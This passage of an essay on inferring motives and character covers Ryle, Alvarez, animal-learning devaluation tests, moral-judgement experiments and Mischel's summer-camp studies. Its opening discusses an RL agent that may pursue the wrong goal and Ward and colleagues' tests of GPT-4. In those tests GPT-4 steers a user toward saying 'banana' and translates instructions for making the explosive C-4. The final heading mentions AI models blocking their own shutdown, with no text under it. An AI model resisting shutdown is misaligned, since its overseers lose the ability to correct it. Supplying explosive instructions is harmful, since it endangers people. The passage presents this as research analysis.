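The agent that ran on might not have recognised the coin, a possibility Langosco and colleagues mention for agents trained with the coin always in the same place. In that case it could still have been looking for coins, like the student who wanted Mexican food but went to the wrong place. The critic's estimates count against this, because a coin made no clear difference to them even at the end of the level, where it had always been during training. But the critic did not choose the moves, so this evidence is indirect.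 The test can show that the agent didn't respond to the coin, but we can't say that it didn't want the coin without knowing what it could recognise.

Ward and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Their test worked well when they instructed the model to make a user say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user mentioned a banana, but it kept hinting when he mentioned an apple. We would expect this if it was trying to get him to say that particular word.

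Ward and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. By the definition, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make an explosive, because it stopped translating once he no longer needed to learn. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized that the French text was about C-4 until the user named it. Or it may have understood the text all along, but the mention of C-4 led it to give avoiding harm more weight relative to being helpful.

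The added sentence changed two things at once, because it both named the explosive and stated that the user already knew how to make it. The gardener's wife caused the same problem when she complained about the mud. A better test would name C-4 without stating that the user knew how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the name alone would be enough to explain the refusal, and there would be no reason to think GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user anything.

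## Whether boasting once from vanity makes a man vain

A man boasts about his career to a stranger at a party, and she correctly concludes that he did it from vanity. She now knows why he boasted, but whether she also knows that he is a vain man depends on what a motive is.

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that the mind is a hidden place where special events cause our actions. One of his examples was a man who boasts on meeting a stranger. Ryle thought that knowing the man's motive meant knowing something about his character. On the view he rejected, the man felt an impulse of vanity, which made him boast.

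Ryle argued that a vain man never feels vain. He is hurt when somebody important forgets his name and cheerful when a rival fails, but he has no special feeling of vanity. If he did, he would have it all the time and would be the first to discover his vanity, but he is usually the last. Ryle made a similar point about a man who studies logic because it interests him. Even if the man felt a twinge of interest every twenty minutes, he would still be working from interest in between.

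Ryle compared motives to the brittleness of a glass that breaks when a stone hits it. We can explain why the glass broke by mentioning the stone or by mentioning that the glass was brittle. To call the glass brittle is to say that it would break if struck, not to report another event just before it broke. In the same way, Ryle thought, to say that the man boasted from vanity is to say that he does whatever he thinks will win admiration and envy whenever he has the chance, and that this boast was an example.

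On this account a motive is a disposition, but Ryle accepted that something also sets off the action. A polite man passes the salt because he is polite, but he passes it at that moment because he heard his neighbour ask for it. Alvarez (2015), in *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions*, argues that this brings Ryle closer to Davidson than one might expect. Both thought that, strictly speaking, only events are causes, and that some event must have triggered the action. They disagreed about dispositions. Davidson counted a person's desires and beliefs as states that help to bring about what he does, while Ryle thought that mentioning a disposition gives people a licence to predict and explain, and does not name any hidden state.

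### The man who took a humble government job

Ryle also described how people settle disputes about motives. In his example, a man gives up a well-paid post during a war for a relatively humble government job. He may have done it from patriotism or to escape military service.

Ryle would first ask the man his motive, but he expected him not to be frank about it, perhaps not even with himself. Ryle would then look at what the man says and does, and what embarrasses him, on this occasion and others. If the man is physically timid and hates regimentation, he probably wanted to avoid the army. If he cares little for money and would sacrifice anything to help win the war, he probably acted from patriotism.

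The man's feelings would do little to show that he is vain. Ryle describes sentimentalists whose hearts sink when they hear that their country is in desperate trouble, but who eat as well as ever. Their chests swell at a march-past, but they avoid marching themselves.

This is sensible advice, and we learned about George Joseph Smith's motive in much the same way, by looking at how he treated his other wives. But the man's character mainly gives us a starting estimate of his motive, and a timid man can still take a job from patriotism. It would help to know whether his old post had also exempted him from service. If it had, and he knew this, he didn't need to change jobs to stay out of the army.

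### Anscombe's objection

Anscombe objected that a man can boast from vanity once without being vain. Perhaps he is usually modest, but he has just lost his job and badly wants a stranger to think well of him. Ryle's account seems to rule this out, because it implies that a man who boasts from vanity is generally inclined to do such things.

Defending Ryle in 1963, B. T. Wilkins pointed out that a law about how someone behaves in certain situations does not specify how often he behaves that way. Alvarez answers that this misses Anscombe's point, which was that someone with no disposition to vanity can still act from vanity. She was not complaining that Ryle's vain man would have to boast too often.

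Ryle could instead reply that the boaster was perhaps disposed to seek admiration only for the length of the party. He would have mentioned his medals, for example, if his salary had not impressed the stranger. Ryle allowed that dispositions can be brief, such as a man's indolence on a single half-holiday. This reply fits the conventional view that a desire is a disposition, and it largely meets Anscombe's objection. But a disposition that lasts one evening is hardly part of a man's character, so Ryle would have to give up his claim that asking about someone's motive is asking about their character.

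Alvarez suspects that Ryle went wrong because character is such a good clue to motive. One of her two reasons for distinguishing them is that we ascribe traits on the basis of motives, not the other way round. Ryle himself observed that nobody could be a cigarette smoker unless he sometimes smoked, and that "he is smoking" does not mean the same as "he is a smoker". Likewise, a man is vain only if he has acted from vanity often enough, so he must be able to act from vanity before he counts as vain.

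Her other reason is that people sometimes act out of character. A generous man can be mean for an afternoon, and his usual generosity does not make his motive that afternoon kind.

In everyday speech, we can say that someone acted from a motive without implying that he often does. If someone says that John joined the tennis club because he is very ambitious, she explains why he joined and also says that he often acts from ambition. If she says only that his motive was ambition, she means that he joined to get ahead, and he may never have done anything like it before.

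### Motives as patterns

The British philosopher Alan White argued in 1958 that it is a mistake to ask what sort of thing a motive is, if not a feeling or a disposition. In his view, motives do not belong on a list with moods, habits and traits, because to give someone's motive is to give a certain kind of explanation of what he did. Alvarez combines this with an idea from Anthony Kenny, another British philosopher, that words such as "ambition" and "jealousy" name familiar patterns linking what a person wants and believes to what he does.

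An avenger wants to harm someone because that person has harmed him, his family or his country, and he believes that what he is about to do will cause suitable harm. Suppose Jill betrays James, and we learn that he once humiliated her father. When we say that she did it for revenge, we are describing the betrayal again in a way that makes sense of it, not reporting another event that came before it. In a similar example from Ryle, a bird is flying south because it is migrating, but the migration is not something separate that makes the bird fly.

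The man at the party wanted the stranger to admire him, thought that boasting would achieve this, and boasted. All of this can happen in one evening, whatever he does on other evenings.

Patterns also show how two people can act on the same fact from different motives. In one of Alvarez's examples, someone gives a man a lethal overdose, and her reason is that he has a painful chronic condition. She acts from compassion if she aims to end his suffering, but from greed if she aims to stop his care from using up her inheritance.

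However, an action may fit several patterns at once. If Jill also stood to make money by betraying James, both revenge and greed would make sense of what she did. Her motive includes only the aims that actually guided her, so we still face Davidson's question of which reason she acted on. Alvarez accepts that a motive explanation may imply a causal one, although she thinks it is not itself causal. Her account convincingly explains what we mean when we call an act revenge, but we still have to find out whether a particular act was revenge.

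### When a repeated act no longer has an aim

Repetition helped to reveal Smith's motive, but someone can also repeat an action until he no longer has any aim in doing it. Suppose the man at the party has told the story of his promotion at every party for twenty years. The first few times, he wanted people to admire him. By now, he may tell it out of habit whenever somebody hands him a drink.

Ryle thought that a man acts from habit if he always does the same thing in similar circumstances, whether or not he is paying attention, and makes no effort to do it better. Afterwards he may not know that he has done it. When he acts from a motive, he is to some extent careful, critical and purposeful, so we can call what he does sensible or silly. Ryle added that the two shade into each other, as when kindliness turns into politeness and politeness into drill.

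Researchers who study animal learning tell them apart with a stricter method, the *devaluation test*. They train an animal to do something for a reward, make the reward worthless to it, and see whether it carries on. In a well-known 1982 experiment, the psychologist Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. He then gave them the pellets followed by an injection that made them ill, until they would no longer eat the pellets, and put the rats back with the lever.

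Rats that had earned 100 pellets during training now pressed the lever less than similar rats that still liked the pellets. Rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as before, although they no longer wanted the pellets. Adams delivered no pellets during the final test. If he had, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing brought something nasty, and he could not have told whether they had been pressing to get pellets when it began.

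The test resembles MacIntyre's question about the gardener, but it changes what the man wants instead of what he believes. He would still think digging pleased his wife but would no longer care whether she was pleased.

People sometimes behave like the rats with longer training. For *The Pull of the Past* (2011), Neal, Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. Among people who usually ate popcorn at the cinema, those given the stale popcorn disliked it but ate about as much as those given the fresh. This did not happen in a meeting room, or when people had to eat with the hand they did not normally use. The habit seems to have depended on being in a cinema and eating with the usual hand.

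Repeating an action many times does not necessarily make it a habit. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which longer training failed to make people less sensitive to the value of a reward.

We could test the man at the party by seating him next to a tax inspector. If he tells her about his enormous bonus in the usual words, he may be boasting from habit, since her admiration is not worth the risk. But he may also be so vain that he wants her admiration anyway. Adams could rule out the equivalent explanation, that his rats still wanted the pellets, because they refused them when he offered them. We would need a similar sign that the man no longer cared whether the inspector admired him.

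### How motives affect people's judgements of character

People usually form a view of someone's character without years of evidence. In a study by Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011), participants read about a man who learns that his girlfriend has been unfaithful and beats up either her or her cat. They judged beating the girlfriend to be the worse act, but thought the man who beat the cat had the worse character. Few people attack animals, so a single attack seemed to reveal more about him.

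Experiments about a man who volunteers to win over a woman show how much a motive can matter when everything else looks good. In *Tainted Altruism*, Newman and Cain (2014) recruited 162 adults online. One group read that he helped at the homeless shelter where the woman worked, another read that he helped at the coffee shop where she worked, and a third read both stories. All three groups learned that he did a good job. They then rated, from 1 to 9, how ethical and moral he was and how much they approved of his actions.

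People who read only about the shelter gave him an average of 4.75, while those who read only about the coffee shop gave him 5.62. The two groups thought he had done similar amounts of good. People who read both stories thought he had done more good at the shelter, and they rated him about equally moral in both places. So the harsher judgement of him at the shelter largely disappeared when people could compare the two.

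In a second experiment, 93 people imagined choosing between a fundraiser whose firm made a profit and a rival who charged less but might also raise less. Newman and Cain based the first fundraiser on Daniel Pallotta, an American whose company raised more than $305 million for charity in nine years but collapsed after the public learned that he earned nearly $400,000 a year. Participants who imagined running a charity gave up an average of about $173,000 to avoid the profit-making firm, while those who imagined running a corporation gave up about $59,000 with the same sums at stake.

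Newman and Cain think that people compare what someone did with what he might have done. When a man helps the homeless for selfish reasons, people imagine him helping unselfishly, and he looks bad by comparison. When he serves coffee for selfish reasons, they don't consider that he could have been helping at a shelter instead.

Newman and Cain tested this explanation with a business owner who wanted more customers and spent millions either on a charity or on advertising. Participants rated him 5.70 if he gave to charity and 6.34 if he advertised, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Other participants, who also read a reminder of what else he could have done with the money, rated him 6.53 for giving to charity and 5.49 for advertising. The reminder reversed the order, as Newman and Cain had predicted.

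A more recent explanation is that people dislike someone who seems to claim praise he has not earned. *Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) repeated the volunteering experiment with 798 Americans and added a version in which the man tells the woman at his interview that he is there only because he wants to date her. The table gives the average moral ratings from both studies.

| Where he volunteers | Newman and Cain | Hafenbrädl, motive hidden | Hafenbrädl, motive admitted |
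|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless shelter | 4.75 | 4.63 | 5.07 |
| Coffee shop | 5.62 | 5.33 | 5.09 |

When the man admitted his motive, the gap between his ratings at the shelter and the coffee shop vanished. This supports Hafenbrädl's explanation, because the man was equally selfish in all the versions. His rating rose at the shelter and fell somewhat at the coffee shop, ending near the middle of the scale in both, so honesty did not simply restore his reputation. He confessed only to the woman, and other people still believed he enjoyed the work.

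These experiments show that a man's motive affects people's judgments of how moral he is. They provide less evidence about whether people ascribe a trait to him, because the ratings combined opinions of the man with opinions of his action, and none recorded what people expected him to do next. The experimenters also told participants the man's motive, whereas observers in ordinary life have to infer it.

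### What cost, effort and speed reveal

Psychologists have found that both children and adults judge motives partly by effort. They infer a stronger motive when a person tries harder, and they judge a helper more favourably if helping was hard work. Similarly, a thief who goes to great lengths to steal looks worse than one who takes an easy opportunity. Cost has a similar effect, but with diminishing returns. A donor who gives $80,000 gets only a little more credit than one who gives $70,000, while a donor who gives $10,000 gets much more credit than someone who gives nothing.

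These cues are reasonable to use if Ryle was right about what makes a motive strong. He thought a motive is strong if a person tends to act on it when it conflicts with his other motives, regardless of how violent his feelings are. In his example, a man who is very avaricious and rather fond of gardening will probably give up orchids that would greatly improve his garden to avoid a small financial loss. A choice that requires no sacrifice does not bring a person's motives into conflict in this way.

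How quickly someone decides can also suggest how conflicted he was. In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character* (2013), Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro described two men who each find a wallet full of cash. One decides at once what to do with it, and the other only after long thought. When both men return the money, people think better of the one who decided quickly, and when both keep it, they think worse of him, because he seems to have had no doubts. For similar reasons, people trust someone who agrees to cooperate without first checking how much he would have to give up.

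A quick decision is weaker evidence of character if the situation forced it. Critcher, Helzer and Tannenbaum (2020), in *Moral character evaluation*, argue that observers want to know whether the right considerations led to the act. They compare this to judging a car's brakes, where a sudden stop shows that the brakes work only if the driver had just pressed the pedal. In their studies, people used details of the situation, including whether it demanded a quick decision, to guess what someone was thinking. A man with one second to act may have had no time to think of the reason that would have made his act admirable.

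All these cues concern a single occasion. Someone might want a thing very badly, and give up a lot for it, just once in his life. The stranger at the party might learn from the man's efforts that he was desperate to impress her, but not whether he would try to impress anyone else.

### When a pattern of motives becomes a trait

A motive has to recur before it can be part of someone's character, and repeating the same action is not enough. Ryle describes an ambitious hotel owner who trains himself to be even-tempered, considerate and honest solely because he wants a larger income. He may treat his guests considerately for years, but the motive that recurs is his desire to get rich. If rudeness were more profitable, he would have a reason to be rude.

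Alvarez thinks that a person has a trait such as generosity only if it has moved them repeatedly, whereas a glass can be brittle without ever breaking. Someone who has never been moved by generosity is not generous. She holds that this is part of what it means to have the trait, and not only a point about how we find out who has it.

Alvarez makes an allowance for people who cannot act as they wish. A man who longs to run away from every danger, but whom other people or circumstances always prevent, is still a coward. A man who feels the same longing but regularly stands his ground is not a coward, although he may be at risk of becoming one. She also connects traits with ease. A mean person finds it easier to be mean than kind, but if he keeps making the effort to be kind, the trait may weaken or even give way to its opposite.

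This helps to explain why people praise a quick good deed more than a slow one, but it also suggests that the praise can be misplaced. The man who thinks for a long time before he returns the wallet may be inclined to greed and have to work at being honest. He has done what an honest man would do, and if he does it often enough, he may come to find it easy.

A trait must also show itself in varied ways. Ryle pointed out that Jane Austen could not show Elizabeth Bennet's kind of pride in *Pride and Prejudice* by having her repeat one characteristic action, and had to show what Elizabeth did, said, thought and felt in many situations. A vain man talks about himself, seeks out famous people, rejects criticism, daydreams about his successes and drops out of conversations about other people's merits. If all we know is that a man tells one story about his promotion, we have little reason to call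 him vain. He may have a narrower disposition, like Smith's tendency to use the same method on one wife after another.

Finally, the motive has to respond to the right circumstances. A vain man wants admiration, so we would expect him to behave differently when there is nobody he wants to impress. A man who boasts in the same way to his colleagues as he does when alone does not show this sensitivity, however often he boasts. Some traits also depend on what the circumstances call for. A coward avoids dangers he ought to face, such as slight ones or those it is his duty to face. Someone who runs out of a burning building may be just as frightened, but that does not make him a coward.

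As with Smith's wives, an observer also has to describe the circumstances well. If she notices that the man boasts only when someone senior is listening, she has to consider whether he wants admiration or a promotion. She could find out more by watching how he behaves towards impressive people who can do nothing for his career.

Alvarez says only that there must be a sufficient number of occasions, not how many are enough. She allows that some acts are so unusual, or done in such circumstances, that a single one may justify ascribing the trait. The boast at the party is not such an act, since most people have probably done something similar. To find out whether the man is vain, the stranger would have to meet him again in different company. Only observation can settle whether real people are consistent enough to have traits in this sense.

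## What aggressive children at a summer camp showed about stable character

Since the 1920s, psychologists have been measuring how consistently people behave. In the first large study, *Studies in the nature of character*, Hartshorne, Maller and colleagues (1928) gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal, such as by copying from an answer key or keeping a coin from a puzzle box. The average correlation between the tests was only about 0.23, so a teacher who caught a girl copying answers learned little about whether she would steal. This was evidence against honesty being a single broad trait. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, who led the project, concluded that children learn to be honest or dishonest in particular situations.

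A year later Theodore Newcomb published a similar result from a summer camp. According to Mischel's *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (2004), Newcomb collected daily records of 51 boys in 21 situations, including how much each boy talked at the table, to see whether the same boys were outgoing everywhere. The average correlation across situations was about 0.14, which shocked him and eventually led him to change fields.

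Walter Mischel reviewed four decades of such findings in a 1968 book. Many psychologists thought he was denying that people have personalities, but he says he meant that researchers had been looking for consistency in the wrong place.

### Six weeks at a summer camp

Mischel went back to a summer camp with Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright. The camp was a residential treatment programme for children with behaviour problems, particularly aggression and poor self-control. The three published their main analysis in 1994, and *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) describes the method. Observers followed children aged 7 to 13 for six weeks, watching each for an average of 167 hours.

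Earlier researchers had usually sorted situations by place or activity, such as the playground or an arithmetic test. But a child may meet both a friend and a bully in the same playground. The camp researchers therefore began by asking children and staff to describe particular campers, and noted the conditions they mentioned, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The most important conditions in these descriptions were whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether it was with an adult or another child.

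The observers then recorded what each child did in five situations. Three were unpleasant: another child teased, provoked or threatened him; an adult warned him; or an adult punished him by keeping him out of an activity for a while. Two were pleasant: another child made a friendly approach, or an adult praised him.

Most children are more aggressive when somebody teases them than when somebody praises them. The researchers didn't want to mistake this common pattern for a trait of one child, so they compared each child's aggression with the average for the same situation. A score of 0 meant the child was as aggressive as the average camper in that situation, and a positive score meant he was more aggressive. A child's five scores formed his *profile*.

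The researchers split the observations of each child into two sets, worked out a profile from each, and correlated the two profiles. If the ups and downs in a child's profile were only chance, these correlations should have averaged zero. All four averages were further above zero than chance would easily explain.

| Behaviour | Average correlation between a child's two profiles |
|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 |
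| Compliance | 0.41 |
| Whining | 0.28 |
| Friendly or helpful talk | 0.19 |

Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than the other children after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when another child made a friendly approach. Compared with the others, Child 28 was most aggressive after friendly approaches and not especially aggressive after warnings. The two were similar in overall verbal aggression, according to the Macmillan textbook caption *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children*. Child 9's two profiles correlated at 0.89 and Child 28's at 0.49.

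Mischel and Shoda call these patterns *if-then profiles*. For example, if an adult warns Child 9, then Child 9 shouts. The patterns did not depend only on whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant. Across the three unpleasant situations alone, the average correlation for verbal aggression was 0.48. For whining, it fell to 0.08, which could easily be due to chance.

The study found real but moderate stability in the children's profiles. With an average of only 0.47, many children's profiles could have changed a good deal, and the result for friendly talk was weak. The researchers compared observations from a single summer at a camp for children with behaviour problems, so the study could not show whether a child would have the same profile at school the following spring. It also confirmed the older finding that a child who was more aggressive than others in one type of situation was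 not reliably more aggressive in another.

### Two boys with six outbursts each

Two invented boys, Tom and Ben, make it easier to see what a profile adds. Each has six outbursts in a week.

| | When other children tease him | When adults warn him | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Ben | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Tom and Ben have the same number of outbursts, but their profiles suggest different motives. Tom seems to want to get back at children who mock him, while Ben seems to resent adults telling him what to do. The staff could therefore help Tom by moving him to a friendlier cabin, but the same move would do nothing for Ben. In Kelley's terms, each boy's anger is distinctive, and what sets it off is a clue to what he wants.

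People do seem to reason this way. Mischel gives the example of two equally aggressive people, one of whom bullies those below him and is charming to those above, while the other does the reverse. Most of us would suspect that they want different things. *Incorporating If . . . Then . . . Signatures in Person Perception* (Mendoza-Denton and Mischel, 2005) found that observers inferred someone's motives from his stable if-then profile, then used those motives to judge his traits. The studies don't show how often observers are right.

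Tom's profile doesn't settle why he lashes out at boys who tease him. He may want revenge, an end to the teasing, or the other boys' respect, or he may have no aim and simply lose his temper. The staff could learn more by noticing what he does when a boy teases him with nobody else around, because he then has less reason to fight if he wants the other boys' respect. If he wants the teasing to stop, he should lose interest in fighting once he finds that telling a counsellor works better.

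Tom may also differ from other boys in what he believes rather than in what he wants. *Translational science in action* (Dodge, 2006) proposes a model of how some children develop a *hostile attributional style*, a tendency to assume that other people mean them harm, and how it contributes to aggression. A boy like this might hit someone over a friendly joke because he thinks it was an insult. He wants revenge for insults no more than other boys do, but he thinks he is insulted more often. As with the student and the food trucks, an observer has to work out whether Tom's beliefs or his desires explain what he does.

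The counts can be misleading. Suppose other children teased Tom 50 times that week, while adults warned him only twice. He would have lashed out 10 per cent of the times children teased him and 50 per cent of the times adults warned him, so warnings may bother him more. The camp researchers dealt with this problem by comparing how likely a child was to react in each situation. Later research by Wright separates how often a child meets a certain kind of event from how he reacts to it, since both affect his total.

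Six outbursts is also a very small sample. If a boy met both situations equally often and was equally likely to lash out in either, his six outbursts would still divide five to one or six to none about 22 per cent of the time by chance. This is one reason the researchers needed to observe each child for so many hours.

### Reading too much character into one act

People usually form an opinion of someone after watching them for less than 167 hours, and they start inferring traits at a young age. Chen, Corriveau and Harris (2017) found that young children in several cultures could remember the traits they associated with other children and use them to predict what those children would do next. Psychologists call the tendency to overestimate how much someone's character, rather than their circumstances, explains their actions the *fundamental attribution error*.

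The standard demonstration comes from *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967), by Edward Jones and Victor Harris. Students read an essay that either defended or criticised Fidel Castro's rule in Cuba. Some learned that the writer had chosen his side, and others that an instructor had assigned it. They estimated the writer's real opinion of Castro on a scale from 10 (strongly against) to 70 (strongly in favour).

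| | The writer chose his side | The instructor chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Essay for Castro | 59.6 | 44.1 |
| Essay against Castro | 17.4 | 22.9 |

When the instructor had chosen the side, the gap between the two essays shrank from about 42 points to about 21, so readers did take the instructions into account. Jones and Harris had expected the gap to disappear, because a student who has to defend Castro will do so whatever the student believes. Many psychologists concluded that readers had made a mistake.

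Walker, Smith and Vul (2015) re-examined this conclusion in *The "Fundamental Attribution Error" Is Rational in an Uncertain World*. They argue that observers seldom know exactly how much pressure a situation exerts, and that if the situation might not fully determine what someone does, his behaviour is still some evidence of what he is like. Inverse planning gives the same answer. Suppose 20 per cent of students favour Castro and that, if told to defend him, 90 per cent of his supporters but only 60 per cent of his opponents would write a persuasive essay. A reader who sees a persuasive essay should then raise the probability that its writer favours Castro from 20 per cent to about 27 per cent.

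These figures are invented, and the right adjustment might be larger or smaller. Jones and Harris would have needed to know how well Castro's opponents argue for him when told to in order to prove that readers had adjusted too much. The experiment shows that people infer attitudes from behaviour even when it was instructed, which is only sometimes an error.

In other cases the error is easier to establish, because we know what most people do. Stanley Milgram ran experiments in which a researcher told volunteers to give a man what they thought were increasingly severe electric shocks. In one version, 65 per cent continued to the maximum of 450 volts, although the man had been screaming to be let out. If about two-thirds of people obey, a volunteer's obedience does little to distinguish him from anyone else, just as we learn little about Zara when she takes the better paid of two similar jobs.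 But psychiatrists Milgram consulted expected only about one person in a thousand to go that far, and anyone who shares their expectation will mistake an obedient volunteer for an exceptionally cruel person.

A mistaken judgement of character may also change the person it is about. Alfano argues that attributing virtues to people can be self-fulfilling, since adults become more generous when told they are generous. If that is right, the staff should probably be careful about calling Tom aggressive where he can hear them, though Alfano's argument is about praise, and blame might have a different effect.

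### The case against broad traits

From 1998 onwards, the American philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used experiments like Milgram's to argue that most people lack the traits that moral philosophers in Aristotle's tradition write about, such as compassion and courage. Harman suspected that we believe in such traits largely because of the fundamental attribution error.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) explains what Harman and Doris meant by a *global trait*. Someone with a global trait shows it both when similar situations recur and across very different situations where it is relevant. A temperate woman, for instance, eats moderately at the same restaurant week after week, and is also moderate at home, at parties and when she drinks. Harman and Doris doubted that many people are consistent across different situations, though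 they did not dispute that people often behave alike in similar ones.

In one of their main examples, participants heard a crash and a woman's cries of pain from the next room. Seventy per cent of those who were alone tried to help, but only 7 per cent of those sitting with a stranger who ignored the noise did. A compassionate person should help even when a stranger ignores the noise. In another example, 88 per cent of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped pick up dropped papers, compared with 4 per cent of those who had not. Researchers have had trouble replicating the dime experiment, so it deserves little weight, although other studies have also found that good moods make people more helpful.

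Harman and Doris concluded that the evidence justifies us in believing that *most* people have neither the traditional virtues nor the traditional vices. They did not claim to have proved that nobody is compassionate, and Doris accepted that a few people might be. Doris thought people do have *local traits*, which are limited to narrow situations. For example, a man might be honest in court but dishonest at cards.

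The experiments support this conclusion less directly than they appear to. Each participant usually faced only one version of the situation, so the results compare groups. If the groups were otherwise alike, more than 60 per cent of people would have helped the woman when alone but not beside the passive stranger. This is striking evidence that helping depends on circumstances, but it does not show whether the people readiest to help in one emergency would also be readiest in the next, which Hartshorne and Newcomb had tried to measure.

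People may also behave differently in the street than in a laboratory. Philpot and colleagues (2019), whose work the encyclopedia describes, examined 219 security-camera recordings of public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of them, so a victim can usually expect some help. But on average fewer than four of the roughly 16 bystanders present stepped in, so she cannot expect help from any particular person.

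The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver think that participants in such experiments fail to help because they are confused and afraid of embarrassing themselves. Someone who stays in his chair while a woman cries out may be indifferent to her, or he may care about her but fear looking foolish if nothing is wrong. If he is afraid, he would get up as soon as the stranger looked worried, because he would no longer risk looking foolish alone. This doesn't make him compassionate in Aristotle's sense, but it does mean that his inaction is weak evidence of indifference.

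Many defenders of Aristotle accept that most people lack the virtues and say that Aristotle did too. He thought that most people avoid wrongdoing because they fear punishment. This reply defends virtue as an ideal, but if it is right, the traditional virtues can't explain what most people do.

### Averages over many occasions

Other critics think that psychologists had been asking too much of a single act. The American psychologist Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that one act is like one question in an examination. A good student may get it wrong and a poor one may guess correctly, but their total marks are much more reliable. A formula known since the early twentieth century, the Spearman–Brown formula, shows how much averaging helps. If any two measurements correlate at *r*, then the average of *n* measurements should correlate with the average of another *n* of the same kind at:

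*nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With the 0.23 from the honesty tests, the formula gives these results:

| Tests in each average | Expected correlation between averages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 0.73 |
| 25 | 0.88 |

The data that seemed to show that honesty hardly exists therefore also imply that some children are reliably more honest than others over many occasions. William Fleeson found a similar contrast in adults. In research published in 2001, he had people record their behavior several times a day for two or three weeks. A typical person was sometimes outgoing and sometimes withdrawn within a few days, but his weekly averages were very close to each other.

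Mischel accepts these results and compares averages to climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but it isn't enough to forecast tomorrow's weather. Tom and Ben have the same average, which hides the difference the staff most need to know about. The camp researchers found differences in both averages and profiles. Some children were more aggressive overall, and children also differed in what made them aggressive.

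Averages are also limited as evidence of character because they measure what people do, not why they do it. Ryle's hotel owner, who is considerate only because it pays, would have a high average for considerate behaviour.

### Situations as the agent sees them

Snow, in *Virtue as Social Intelligence*, argues that the experiments Harman and Doris rely on test for consistency across the wrong kinds of situations. Researchers group situations that look similar to an outsider, when they should group those that mean the same thing to the person in them. A man who hears criticism at the bowling alley and at the office may react defensively in both places. An observer who sorts his behavior into work and play would miss the similarity.

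Some evidence for this comes from a study in which Mischel and Philip Peake measured the conscientiousness of 63 students at an American college in classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students who described themselves as consistently conscientious were no more consistent from one situation to another than the rest. But when Mischel and Shoda reanalysed the data, the if-then profiles of these students had an average stability of nearly 0.5, while those of the others were hardly stable. So a student who never misses a deadline but never tidies her room may be right to think of herself as consistent, if she thinks that deadlines matter and tidiness doesn't.

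But being consistent by one's own standards is not enough for virtue. Wilson and Miller (2018), in *Virtue Epistemology and Developing Intellectual Virtue*, discuss an example in which Snow imagines being reliably compassionate, but only towards small animals. She would have a real and stable trait, but would still have to learn to care about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Harman and Doris could accept most of Mischel's theory, since it doesn't imply that people's stable patterns are broad or good.

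An observer who sorts situations by what they mean to the agent can make anybody look consistent if she decides which ones were alike only after seeing what the person did. If Tom hit a boy at lunch and ignored one at the lake, she can say that the lunchtime remark must have hurt him more. The camp researchers avoided this by choosing the five situations in advance and checking each child's profile against a second set of observations. Anyone who explains inconsistent behaviour by how the person saw things needs a similar check.

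### Mixed character

Aristotle's followers sort people into the virtuous, the vicious, and two kinds in between: the *continent*, who do the right thing despite temptation, and the *incontinent*, who give in to it. The philosopher Christian Miller (2023) argues that fifty years of psychological research show that character is more complicated than these four categories can describe, and that we should speak of *mixed character* instead. Mixed traits affect what someone does in many different situations, but they combine good dispositions with bad ones, and are not good enough to be virtues or bad enough to be vices.

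A person with a mixed trait might be moved by other people's distress and also by fear of embarrassment. If he is alone when he hears the woman cry out, he has no embarrassment to fear, so he helps her. If a calm stranger is sitting beside him, he may be too afraid of embarrassing himself to help. On this view his character is the same in both cases, and we can predict what he will do if we know both motives and roughly how strong they are.

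This fits the experiments better than saying that he has no character. But it could become too easy to apply, since we can find some mixture of motives to fit any behaviour once we have seen it. Miller's account is informative about a particular person only if we can use it to predict which circumstances will bring out which motive.

Recent research on dishonesty also suggests that both character and circumstances matter. Markowitz (2021) gave 114 people a chance to cheat for gain, in conditions that either encouraged or discouraged it. Both the conditions and the participants' scores on personality questionnaires predicted cheating, but the effects of personality differed between conditions. Data on 5,757 people from several laboratories supported the same conclusion. These results don't show that the same people cheat everywhere, but they would be hard to explain if people had no stable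 differences at all.

Dishonesty also seems to cluster by area of life. When researchers asked people in China, Colombia, Germany, Portugal and the United States how likely they would be to act dishonestly in eight areas, a person's answers were more alike within an area than between areas. This supports the idea of traits that are narrower than general dishonesty but broader than dishonesty in one specific situation. However, the answers were people's own predictions, and dishonest people may not report their dishonesty accurately.

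### The kind of character that remains

People differ reliably in how they behave on average, and at least some also differ reliably in what provokes them. The evidence gives little support to the idea that character is an illusion, and just as little to the idea that most people are honest or dishonest, kind or cruel, whatever the circumstances.

The most defensible notion of character is conditional. It defines a trait as a lasting disposition to be moved by a certain motive when the person thinks the circumstances call for it. Traits can be broad or narrow, and most people probably have a mixture of good and bad ones. This notion allows Aristotle's virtues to exist as a rare achievement, and it fits Alvarez's view that a trait requires a recurring motive.

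Words like "aggressive" remain useful as summaries. A camp director deciding how many counsellors to hire may only need to know that Tom and Ben each have about six outbursts a week. But a counsellor about to warn one of them needs to know how that particular boy reacts to warnings.

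## Why some AI models blocked their own shutdown

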